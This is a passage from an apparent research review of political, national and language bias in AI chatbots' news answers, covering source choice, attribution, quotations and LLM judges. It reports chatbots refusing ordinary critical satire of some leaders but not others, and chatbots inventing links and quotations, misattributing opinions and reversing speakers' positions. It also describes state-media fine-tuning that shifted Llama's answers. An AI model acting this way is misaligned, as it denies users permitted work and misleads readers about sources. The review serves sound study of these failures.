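Citing such an outlet is sometimes reasonable. An answer about China's position on Taiwan may need to quote Chinese state media, and can do so fairly if it identifies them. Some of Forum AI's examples are harder to defend. Claude cited Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has, and ChatGPT cited RT, a Russian state outlet, to explain why the American left criticises Donald Trump.

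The number of answers with "at least one" state media source also depends on how many links a chatbot gives. If each link has a 2% chance of leading to state media, an answer with 5 links has a 10% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98⁵), and an answer with 20 links has a 33% chance. Chatbots may therefore differ partly because some give more links than others. Comparing the share of all links that lead to state media would be fairer.

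For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, which makes the finding look less specific to chatbots. Claude cited such sites more often when it failed to correct a false story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or the stories with the most state coverage may have had the least coverage from reliable sources. The small study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* supports the second possibility. It found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated chatbots by flooding the web, and attributed references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in credible information.

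Any such count depends on which outlets qualify as state media. Al Jazeera and the BBC are the hardest cases, because Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera and a compulsory licence fee pays for most of the BBC. A list based on public funding would include both, so a list that includes only Al Jazeera has to be based on editorial control. The argument for that distinction is that the BBC's charter protects its independence and it regularly criticises British governments, whereas Al Jazeera rarely criticises Qatar's rulers. However, much of Al Jazeera's reporting has nothing to do with Qatar, and a single label for the whole outlet treats a report on a Brazilian election the same as one on Qatar's emir.

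How a study classifies outlets has a large effect on its results. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, counts Al Jazeera as state-aligned. FDD found state-aligned sources in 57% of answers to questions about international conflicts, with Al Jazeera among the most common. It attributes this to Western newspapers' paywalls and crawler blocks, since state outlets are free to read. In Yang's data, Al Jazeera is a high-quality, left-leaning outlet. A link to Al Jazeera can therefore count as propaganda in one study, as a good source in another and as evidence of a liberal slant in a third. Researchers should publish their lists and report results with and without the disputed outlets.

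### Commercial sources and source quality

Commercial sources were even more common than state media. More than 45% of the answers in Forum AI's test cited at least one retailer, consulting firm, investment bank or similar business, including 74% of Grok's and 56% of ChatGPT's. When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an ammunition seller whose blog is called the "Resistance Library". Better answers to the same question used polls from Pew and Gallup. On other topics a commercial source may be the best one, such as a bank's report on interest rates.

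Forum AI also scores the quality of each answer's sources out of 100. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), the score is based on whether the sources are authoritative and appropriate, a standard set by experts in fields such as intelligence, journalism, law and economics. A high score is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. *NewsBench* (2026) reports that Claude had the highest average score, 81.5, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims, while ChatGPT scored 74.3 and 91.1% of its answers were free of false claims.

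Like NewsGuard, Forum AI has a product to promote, since its judge models use technology that it owns. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, formerly ran news partnerships at Meta, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The commercial interest matters more for results that are harder to check independently. Anyone with the answers and a list of outlets could recount the links to Global Times, but an outsider would need Forum AI's judges to recalculate a quality score of 81.5.

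## Crediting claims and quotations to the right source

A chatbot that chooses good sources can still fail at attribution. Suppose a news article about Norvale includes this sentence: "The cap has cost the city 2,000 homes," said Ruth Hale, who chairs the landlords' association. A chatbot that uses the article can go wrong in five ways:

- **It names no source.** "By one estimate, the cap has cost the city 2,000 homes."
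- **It names the wrong source.** "The housing department says the cap has cost the city 2,000 homes."
- **Its link does not support the claim.** The answer credits Hale but links to an article about mortgage rates.
- **It alters or invents a quotation.** "The cap has destroyed this city," Hale said.
- **It restates an opinion as fact.** "The cap has cost the city 2,000 homes."

The restated opinion is the hardest to notice, because the words match the article and a link to it would look like good support. A reader would have to open the article to learn that the figure comes from the landlords. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

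### When a failure is a bias

Many attribution failures are errors but not bias. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a catalogue of chatbot failures from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes how ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The speaker was his economy minister. Both people belong to the same government, so the mistake hardly changes a reader's view of the deal.

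When a chatbot repeats a partisan claim without saying who made it, readers don't know to discount it, which helps the speaker. A chatbot that does this regularly probably favours the people news articles quote most, such as government spokespeople, even if it treats left and right alike.

The other failures can favour either side, so researchers have to check whether they favour one more than the other. When asked "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. That answer favoured the administration. ChatGPT's answer favoured the administration's critics, because it called the methods "simplistic, even flawed" and credited that description to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Counting these only as two attribution failures would hide which side each one favoured.

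The comparison should use rates, not counts. Suppose a chatbot omits the speaker for 30 of 300 claims by Norvale's landlords and 30 of 100 claims by its tenants. The rates are 10% and 30%, a gap almost five times as large as its standard error. This benefits the tenants, because their claims read as fact more often. An altered quotation is more likely to hurt the person misquoted, so adding the two kinds of failure together could hide a bias in both.

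### The toolkit's list of sourcing failures

The toolkit accompanies EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Sourcing was the most common serious problem they found. Yezza and colleagues divide it into 14 categories, which fall into five groups:

| Problem | Categories | Example |
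|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | No sources at all; no source for a key claim | Copilot answered whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator without citing anything |
| Unsuitable sources | Irrelevant; too many or too few; out of date; wrong type, such as satire; poor editorial control; partisan without saying so | Copilot cited a BBC page from 2006 for a bird flu vaccine trial supposedly under way |
| Unsupported claims | The source does not contain or support the claim | Perplexity said a German news site described Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the cited page did not |
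| Sources that are hard to check | Paywalled, in another language or only a home page; invented links | Gemini gave addresses for articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that never existed |
| Misleading credits | False claim that an outlet has no coverage; credit to an outlet without a link to it; agency reports credited to the outlet that republished them | Gemini credited CBC News for claims about the Los Angeles fires but linked to five other sites |

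Unsuitable sources, including partisan sites that pose as local news, are mostly a problem of source selection. The toolkit lists quotation faults separately: invented words, altered words, a wrong or misleadingly described speaker, and missing quotation marks. Two more categories cover opinions that an answer presents as fact or credits to the wrong person or group.

Crediting an opinion to a news outlet that only reported it can make the outlet look partisan. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" accused Orbán of undermining democratic institutions. SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had only reported the criticism. Some readers would give the criticism more weight because a public broadcaster seemed to endorse it, while others would conclude that SVT was biased.

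The list is a good checklist, but its categories don't show which side a failure helps. Two features of the study also affect how often each failure appeared. The journalists told the chatbots to use reporting from the journalists' own organisations where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to name outlets it had not used. The journalists were also judging how chatbots treated their own employers, so they knew enough to spot a false credit but also had a reason to judge it severely.

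### Checking links and quotations

To check attribution in thousands of answers, researchers split each answer into separate claims, download the pages it cites for each one, and ask a person or a judge model whether those pages support the claim. Working claim by claim matters because one answer often mixes supported and unsupported statements. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) traces two standard measures to a 2023 test called ALCE:

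citation recall = claims that their cited pages support ÷ all claims

citation precision = links that help to support their claim ÷ all links

Suppose an answer about Norvale makes 10 claims and gives 8 links. The linked pages support 6 of the claims, and 6 of the links help support them. Recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 and precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Researchers need both measures because a chatbot could get perfect precision by giving one good link and leaving the other nine claims uncited.

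Neither measure reliably detects an opinion restated as fact. If an answer states that the cap has led to the loss of 2,000 homes and links to the article that quotes Hale, a judge may well decide that the article supports this, because the same claim appears there. A better check also covers who makes the claim in the article and whether the answer names them.

Judging whether a source supports a claim is also hard to automate. On the AttributionBench test, a version of GPT-3.5 trained further for the task reached an F1 of only about 80%, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. Most of its mistakes involved nuanced information. Newer models should do better, but even a fairly accurate judge can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the judge classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It flags 80 of the unsupported claims, but also 180 of the supported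 ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* therefore recommends using automated judges to find doubtful claims and people to decide the important ones.

Checking a figure requires reading the source, not just searching it for the number. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined research papers written by AI agents, and its human checkers found 53 unsupported numbers. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or statistic. A news answer could make the same mistake by reporting Norvale's 30% fall in building as a fall in evictions. Searching the cited page for the number would not reveal the error, because the number would be there.

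A program can check a quotation word for word, but it needs the right original to compare it with. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, so a check against news coverage could have missed the error that a transcript would have revealed. Exact matching also fails when the chatbot translates a quotation, so somebody has to judge whether the translation keeps the meaning.

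### From the Tow Center test to AI Overviews

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports an early large test of attribution. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results, so the task was possible with an ordinary search.

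When the tools could not find the article, they usually gave a wrong or speculative answer instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation. The test dates from early 2025, and the tools have changed greatly since then. Identifying an excerpt is also an unusual request. The researchers did not compare errors by political side.

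By February 2026, it was fairly rare for chatbots to give no sources, at least when the prompt asked for them. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, the six chatbots gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of their answers. However, of the 1,497 wrong answers, 67 credited a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, and 23 dropped or misused a qualifier, for example by confusing "proposed" with "enacted". When some chatbots could not find the article containing a quotation, they answered from general knowledge of the subject instead of from what the speaker had said. Such answers may sound plausible, which makes the error harder to notice than an obviously invented quotation.

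Many of the links also fail to support the text beside them. Oumi, a start-up that builds models for checking claims, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times in late 2025 and early 2026. It asked Google more than 4,000 factual questions and used its own judge model to compare each sentence of the overviews with the passages cited. During this period, Google moved the overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of overviews with the correct answer rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to the 39% that Oumi reports for Gemini 3.

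The cited passages supported 67% of individual claims. The other third could still be true, and some may have had support elsewhere on the page, because Oumi checked only the linked passages. Oumi sells the technology behind its judge, and the hand check it describes covered just 25 accurate overviews. Google said the study had "serious holes" and objected that the questions were not typical of real searches. They were also general knowledge questions without opposing sides, so the results are evidence of weak attribution but not of bias.

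### Opinions that turn into facts

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested how chatbots attribute claims on the kind of task a reporter might give them. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They gave 10, 100 or all 300 of these to Gemini and to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. ChatGPT got only 10 or 100 because it accepted at most 100 documents per project. They made five requests, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of a court case with page numbers.

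Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination, a statement the documents did not support. Few were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools added interpretations, such as saying that an article was "written for a general audience", or removed the speaker from a claim. Hagar and colleagues call this removal "attribution drift". One tool presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. Phrases such as "is seen as" were little better because they left out who held the view.

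Attribution drift could easily have favoured supporters of a ban. Two of the five requests asked only for arguments in favour of one, so many of the opinions that could be misreported as facts came from its supporters. Even a tool that dropped attributions at random would have made their case look stronger. The study did not count the drift by side or report how many of the hallucinations were of this kind, so it identifies a possible source of bias but does not measure it.

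The rates for the individual tools are also uncertain. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated in 40% of their answers and NotebookLM in 13% (2 of 15). The researchers attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its use of citations, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. One researcher labelled all the answers, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed.

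### Quotations that change sides

*Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) is the clearest test of whether attribution failures affect some sources more than others. Yoo and Shin gave seven models ten short statements about a political topic, each from a named supporter of a left-wing or right-wing position, and asked for a news article. The mix ranged from one left-wing statement and nine right-wing ones to the reverse. The models wrote 10,850 articles across 31 topics. The instructions allowed them to take a side but required them to quote the statements without distorting their meaning.

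Every model reversed the speaker's position in 33% to 38% of its quotations. In Norvale, a tenant might say, "The cap kept me in my home," and the article would quote the tenant as saying, "The cap will force me out of my home." Every model reversed more quotations when speakers stated their views explicitly than when they only implied them, so vague statements don't explain the problem.

For all seven models, more than half of the reversals turned right-wing speakers into left-wing ones. The share was 67% for a DeepSeek model, 56% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for GPT-4o. The formula for one-sided refusals also works for testing these gaps. DeepSeek had 429 more right-to-left reversals than left-to-right ones, out of roughly 1,280, so z = 429 ÷ √1,280, or about 12. GPT-4o had 39 more out of roughly 975, so z is about 1.2, and the gap could easily be due to chance. These z values somewhat overstate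 the certainty, because the models wrote five articles from each set of statements.

All but one of the models quoted left-wing supporters more often than right-wing ones, so a right-wing speaker's risk of a reversal was even higher than the counts suggest. Yoo and Shin argue that models with stronger political preferences distort quotations more unevenly. GPT-4o fits this argument poorly, because it preferred the left-wing statement in 98% of forced choices, more than any other model, but its reversals were the closest to even of the three.

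The reversal rate should not be applied to chatbots' answers about the news, because the models were writing articles from a list of statements and the prompt described them as journalists with no duty to be neutral. That wording may have encouraged one-sided articles, but the same prompt prohibited misquotation. GPT-4o labelled the quotations, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people (a kappa of at least 0.96), but this comparison covered only 150 articles about immigration, all written by one model. A rate of one in three is high enough to justify a wider check.

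Reversals can be far more lopsided when a model rewrites people's own words. In one result from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), rewriting turned 16.64% of texts opposing abortion into texts in favour of it, but only 1.69% of texts in favour into texts against it. The paper relies on predicted stances, so prediction errors could account for some of the gap.

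## Differences between countries and languages

A left-right scale cannot measure bias between countries or differences between languages. A chatbot that treats Democrats and Republicans alike can still favour one country over another, for example by calling a border raid by one country a "security operation" and a similar raid by its neighbour an "invasion". It can also give different accounts of the same event in different languages.

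Researchers usually look for these biases by changing only the country, leader or language in a prompt and comparing the answers. The difficulty is that countries really do differ. A chatbot that described elections in Norway and North Korea in the same terms would be guilty of false balance, so unequal answers are evidence of bias only if nothing about the two countries justifies them. There are several ways to deal with this:

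- **Invent the facts.** If a prompt fully describes an imaginary attack, the attacker's name shouldn't change the legal analysis.
- **Compare models on the same leader.** Emmanuel Macron and Vladimir Putin have different records, but each man's record is the same for every model. If one model rates Putin much higher than the others do, the gap comes from the models.
- **Use an outside yardstick.** Researchers can compare a model's ratings of countries with an independent index.
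- **Change only the language.** The facts about China's government are the same whether someone asks in Chinese or in English.

*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) compares models' ratings with the World Press Freedom Index. The models rated press freedom too low overall, but their ratings were more generous for countries that have little of it, such as China. This pattern may not be political, because a model that avoids extreme scores will overrate the least free countries and underrate the freest. But avoiding extreme scores wouldn't explain why the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek rated China more generously than Western models did.

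### Swapping countries in invented conflicts

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on invented violations of international law. The 61 scenarios covered war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, aggression and maritime violations. Each prompt had two versions, which swapped the attacker and the target but kept everything else the same, including invented place names such as "Eastville". The model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the target. This produced 800 pairs of prompts per model, or 5,600 in total.

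Half of the 32 country pairs were rivals. Of these, eight had fought since 2020, such as Russia and Ukraine, and eight were in a tense dispute, such as China and the United States. The other 16 were controls: eight real pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight fictional ones, such as Estrygon and Barataria. The controls were needed because any two long answers differ somewhat, even when the differences aren't political.

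A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers on five points: wording, the seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. It scored each from 0 (no inconsistency) to 3 (such as opposite legal conclusions), for a maximum of 15. The effect of the countries is the average score for rivals minus the average for controls:

| Model | Rivals | Controls | Difference |
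|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |

All seven models treated rivals less evenly than controls. The differences ranged from 0.50 points (Gemma 4 31B) to 2.11 points, and all were statistically significant. A moderate inconsistency on one point scores 2, so the largest difference equals about one extra moderate inconsistency per pair of answers. For six of the seven models, the increase was greatest in wording. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's inconsistency also appears in the controls, although it looks more biased than the larger Qwen model when only rivals are compared.

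Answers were least even on China and Taiwan (5.33 on average) and Russia and Ukraine (5.24). The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on pairs involving China than on other pairs of rivals. No other model scored more than 0.55 points higher on the China pairs.

Much of Qwen3.5-122B's unevenness came from rejecting a scenario's premise, for example by calling the events factually wrong. In 22.3% of rival pairs, it did this for only one of the two countries. Leaving out pairs with a rejected premise lowers its score for rivals from 4.96 to 3.27.

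Whether this is bias depends on the task. A model may rate an attack by one country as less plausible because of real history, and that knowledge would be useful in an answer about the news. Telling models to accept the hypothetical premise reduced the scores of both Qwen models, which suggests that plausibility played a part. But the task here was a legal analysis of stated facts, and a model that analyses those facts for one country and disputes them for the other is applying different standards.

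An unhelpful model can also get a low score. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for rivals, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. The score measures how unequal two answers are but doesn't show which country benefits. Hiding the countries' names from the judge barely changed its scores, which suggests that any national preferences of its own had little effect. The tests were in English and did not include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

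### Criticism of leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds. Euronews reported the study in July 2026 under the headline *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones*, but the second group is "permissive" rather than Western.

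The Board put seven requests to ten models in March 2026, each about four leaders or institutions per place and each five times, and received 13,524 answers. Two of the requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Models refused these 34% of the time for restrictive places and 14% for permissive ones. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
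|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once explaining that it couldn't make one about Xi "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia.

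Caution about the user's safety could justify some of the gap. The flyer prompt began "There is a protest in" the country concerned, and handing out such a flyer is far more dangerous in Bangkok than in London. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane protesting against events in China, but its flyer prompt did not cover protests held abroad. The safety argument is weaker for limericks, because the user need not take them to a protest, and most models refused limericks less often than flyers.

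Speech laws don't explain how models treat Taiwan. Taiwan protects criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject is, as well as to local law. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor says the causes are unknown and many of the effects could come from poor checking rather than deliberate censorship.

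When the Board asked for a yes or no on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job or deserved support or protest, models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive countries. When they answered, they were more likely to support permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. That advice often reflected caution rather than approval, since 57% of the answers against protesting in restrictive countries mentioned risk, compared with 12% in permissive ones.

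### Whether models favour their home countries

*Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, asked four older models to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. It surveyed GPT-4o-mini 5,000 times, DeepSeek 1,200 times, Grok 3,000 times and the French model Mistral 10,000 times.

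All four models rated Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably, and Putin and Trump unfavourably. Every model except DeepSeek rated Xi negatively overall. The audit separates absolute bias, which compares leaders within one model, from relative bias, which compares models on one leader. DeepSeek rated Macron above Xi and gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan, so it showed no absolute bias towards its home country. But it rated Xi significantly higher than the other three models did, which is a relative bias. Mistral showed no relative bias towards Macron.

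Relative bias is the better measure here because it cancels out the leaders' real records, but it has no neutral baseline. If the Western models underrate Xi, DeepSeek could look biased because it is closer to the truth. Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a gap in this audit, because thousands of repeated answers make even tiny differences significant.

Favouritism can affect accuracy too. When the researchers made GPT and DeepSeek more favourable to a leader, the models agreed more often with false stories that flattered that leader. Their agreement with false attacks on the leader changed less consistently.

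DeepSeek's home bias looks stronger in the Oversight Board's newer test. DeepSeek V3.2 took the favourable side in all 60 of its yes-or-no answers about China's leaders and institutions. The older DeepSeek R1 did so in 84% of its answers on China but only 2% on Turkey, so it didn't favour every government. The yes-or-no format may exaggerate the contrast, because models can't give a mildly positive answer.

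Home bias can also appear as a refusal to answer. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots failed more often mainly because they often declined to answer. Their failure rate therefore includes refusals, which may leave users no better informed but do not give them a false answer.

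### The same question in another language

The effects of a model's origin and its language are hard to separate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts probably influence it more than they influence a model that supports many languages. Researchers can hold the developer constant by asking the same model the same question in two languages.

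*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *Nature* in May 2026, compared models' answers in English and the local language for 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where media freedom was low, and showed little difference where it was high. In a blind comparison of answers about China, nine annotators found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the country's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. That figure comes from GPT-3.5, an old model, but the pattern held when the team repeated its tests on current ones. On questions unrelated to China, the results were no different from chance, so Chinese-language answers are not just more positive in general.

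The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, so the researchers looked for a mechanism in the training data. In CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched text from state-coordinated media. Among those that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This shows that state media in training data can shift a model's answers, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the shift in commercial chatbots comes from state media.

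The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

The language of a prompt can affect the answers of both Western and Chinese models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. It found framing in line with the Chinese state's position in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones. The share was higher in Chinese for every model, including those from outside China, and the increase came mostly from wording and emphasis rather than refusals.

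By contrast, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that switching languages rarely changed a model's position on a country. The findings are compatible, because an answer can become more favourable to a government without changing its position. The 75.3% figure also shows only how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much.

Chatbots can give both more false claims and more slanted wording in one language than in another. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of Mandarin answers and 24% of English ones. Stock phrases from Chinese propaganda, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones. Mistral's chatbot said in English that there was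 no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but in Mandarin it said they had, and cited the state news agency Xinhua.

With 220 answers per language, the gap in false claims is only just larger than chance would plausibly produce, and ten claims are few to generalize from. The evidence for the gap in phrases is stronger. Three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, went against the overall pattern and repeated more false claims in English than in Mandarin.

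### Hindi news from English sources

Answers also vary by language for reasons other than state media. In the audit of 2,100 same-day BBC news questions by Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages, and all six chatbots did worst in Hindi. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within about two points of accuracy in English, so the chatbots were not generally weaker outside English.

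The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, and the researchers attribute most of the failures to retrieval. English Wikipedia was the most cited website for the Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations. The most cited India-focused outlets were the Hindustan Times (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%), of which only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. Because 3.1% is a small share, the ranking alone doesn't prove that English pages outnumbered Hindi ones. But English sources also ranked high for the Russian questions, where English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations and the leading Russian-language outlet, RBC, received 2.2%.

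If a chatbot's search engine finds news from some countries and languages more reliably than others, its answers will cover them unevenly too, because they can only include what the search returns. Suppose a Hindi newspaper reports that wells have run dry in 40 villages, while an English-language site reports that rainfall across the state was close to normal. If the search engine has not indexed the Hindi article, or fails to match the villages' names, the chatbot will find only the English page. Its answer to a reader in one of the villages may summarise that page accurately and still say there is no drought. This can happen even if the model itself is not biased for or against the villagers.

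The losses in the audit followed this pattern. The Hindi failures often involved village-level incidents, local administration or statements by people whom English-language media rarely cover. A model can fall back on an English page for a national story, but a local event may have no such page, and the answer then omits it.

The Hindi gap is partly due to BBC Hindi publishing more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. The gap is smaller, but still present, when questions on the same topic are compared. Scores in all six languages also overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because the questions were multiple-choice. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average.

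Relying more on Hindi pages would probably improve answers about Indian villages, but doing the same in Mandarin could bring in more state media. A chatbot therefore needs to judge which local outlets are independent and cannot simply match its sources to the user's language.

### False stories from foreign governments

In English, popular chatbots resist foreign propaganda fairly well. For a test with NPR, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in mid-July 2026 about 15 false stories from Russia, China, Iran or their allies, using a neutral question and a loaded prompt for each story. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six corrected the premise.

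The strict standard required an answer to correct the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

The chatbots also left false stories completely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the links, although Google's debunked most of the stories. Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

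These results don't contradict the findings in Mandarin, because every question was in English. They measure how well chatbots resist propaganda from the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments, not whether chatbots treat countries even-handedly. Every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything those governments said would have scored 100%. A test of country bias would also need true stories from those governments and false ones from Western governments.

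## Grading thousands of answers and checking the graders

Most large studies of slant use language models as judges, so their results depend on how closely those judges match people. Forum AI's benchmark *NewsBench* scales up a few hundred expert judgements to thousands of automated ones. It reports how well the experts agreed with each other, how well the judges agreed with the experts, and what the judges found in about 12,500 answers from four chatbots.

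### From expert rules to automated verdicts

The benchmark has 3,135 prompts from three sources:

| Origin | Prompts | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on Reddit, social media and forums | 1,500 | 48% | Keep the wording of real users |
| Experts | 750 | 24% | Probe rare but important failures |
| Synthetic | 885 | 28% | Fill gaps, balance politically lopsided prompts and cover new events |

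About a third of the prompts are about current events, and Forum AI replaces roughly 500 a month. The prompts use real users' wording, which should give models few clues that an auditor is asking.

To write the grading rules, Forum AI first interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information. It drafted guidelines from these interviews, and subject specialists applied them to real chatbot answers. The researchers revised the guidelines where the specialists disagreed, and repeated the process until agreement stopped improving. Raters using the guidelines judge whether an answer follows a stated rule, not whether they personally find it biased.

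The flowchart for grading neutrality starts with the type of prompt. A request for a speech in favour of Norvale's rent cap is "directed", so the model should carry it out faithfully, even though the speech will be one-sided. "Why has the rent cap failed?" is "loaded", so the model should correct the premise without overcorrecting. "Should Norvale keep the cap?" is "normative", so the model should give a balanced answer. Factual and open-ended prompts have their own rules. The flowchart ends in a pass or a fail for "approximate neutrality". A second flowchart sorts the failures into left-leaning, right-leaning and no clear lean, based on signs such as the premises an answer accepts and the requests it refuses.

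Specialists then labelled about 300 prompt-answer pairs for neutrality and 200 for political lean. Senior experts settled difficult disagreements, and the final verdicts became the gold labels. To build each judge, the researchers gave a language model the guidelines as instructions and compared its verdicts with the gold labels. Where the two differed, an AI coding agent proposed changes to the instructions. The researchers repeated this until the judge's performance levelled off or reached a set target.

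Repeated adjustment can fit a judge to the quirks of the calibration examples, so the researchers measured its final performance on separate test sets of about 160 pairs for neutrality and 100 for lean. In total, about 460 expert verdicts on neutrality support some 12,500 automated ones. Models judged the full set, although Forum AI describes it as "expert-judged responses".

### How closely the judges match the experts

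The table shows the results on the held-out test sets. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, with every category counted equally.

| Task | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge's macro F1 | Judge's verdicts that match the gold label | Model used as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (pass or fail) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 86% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
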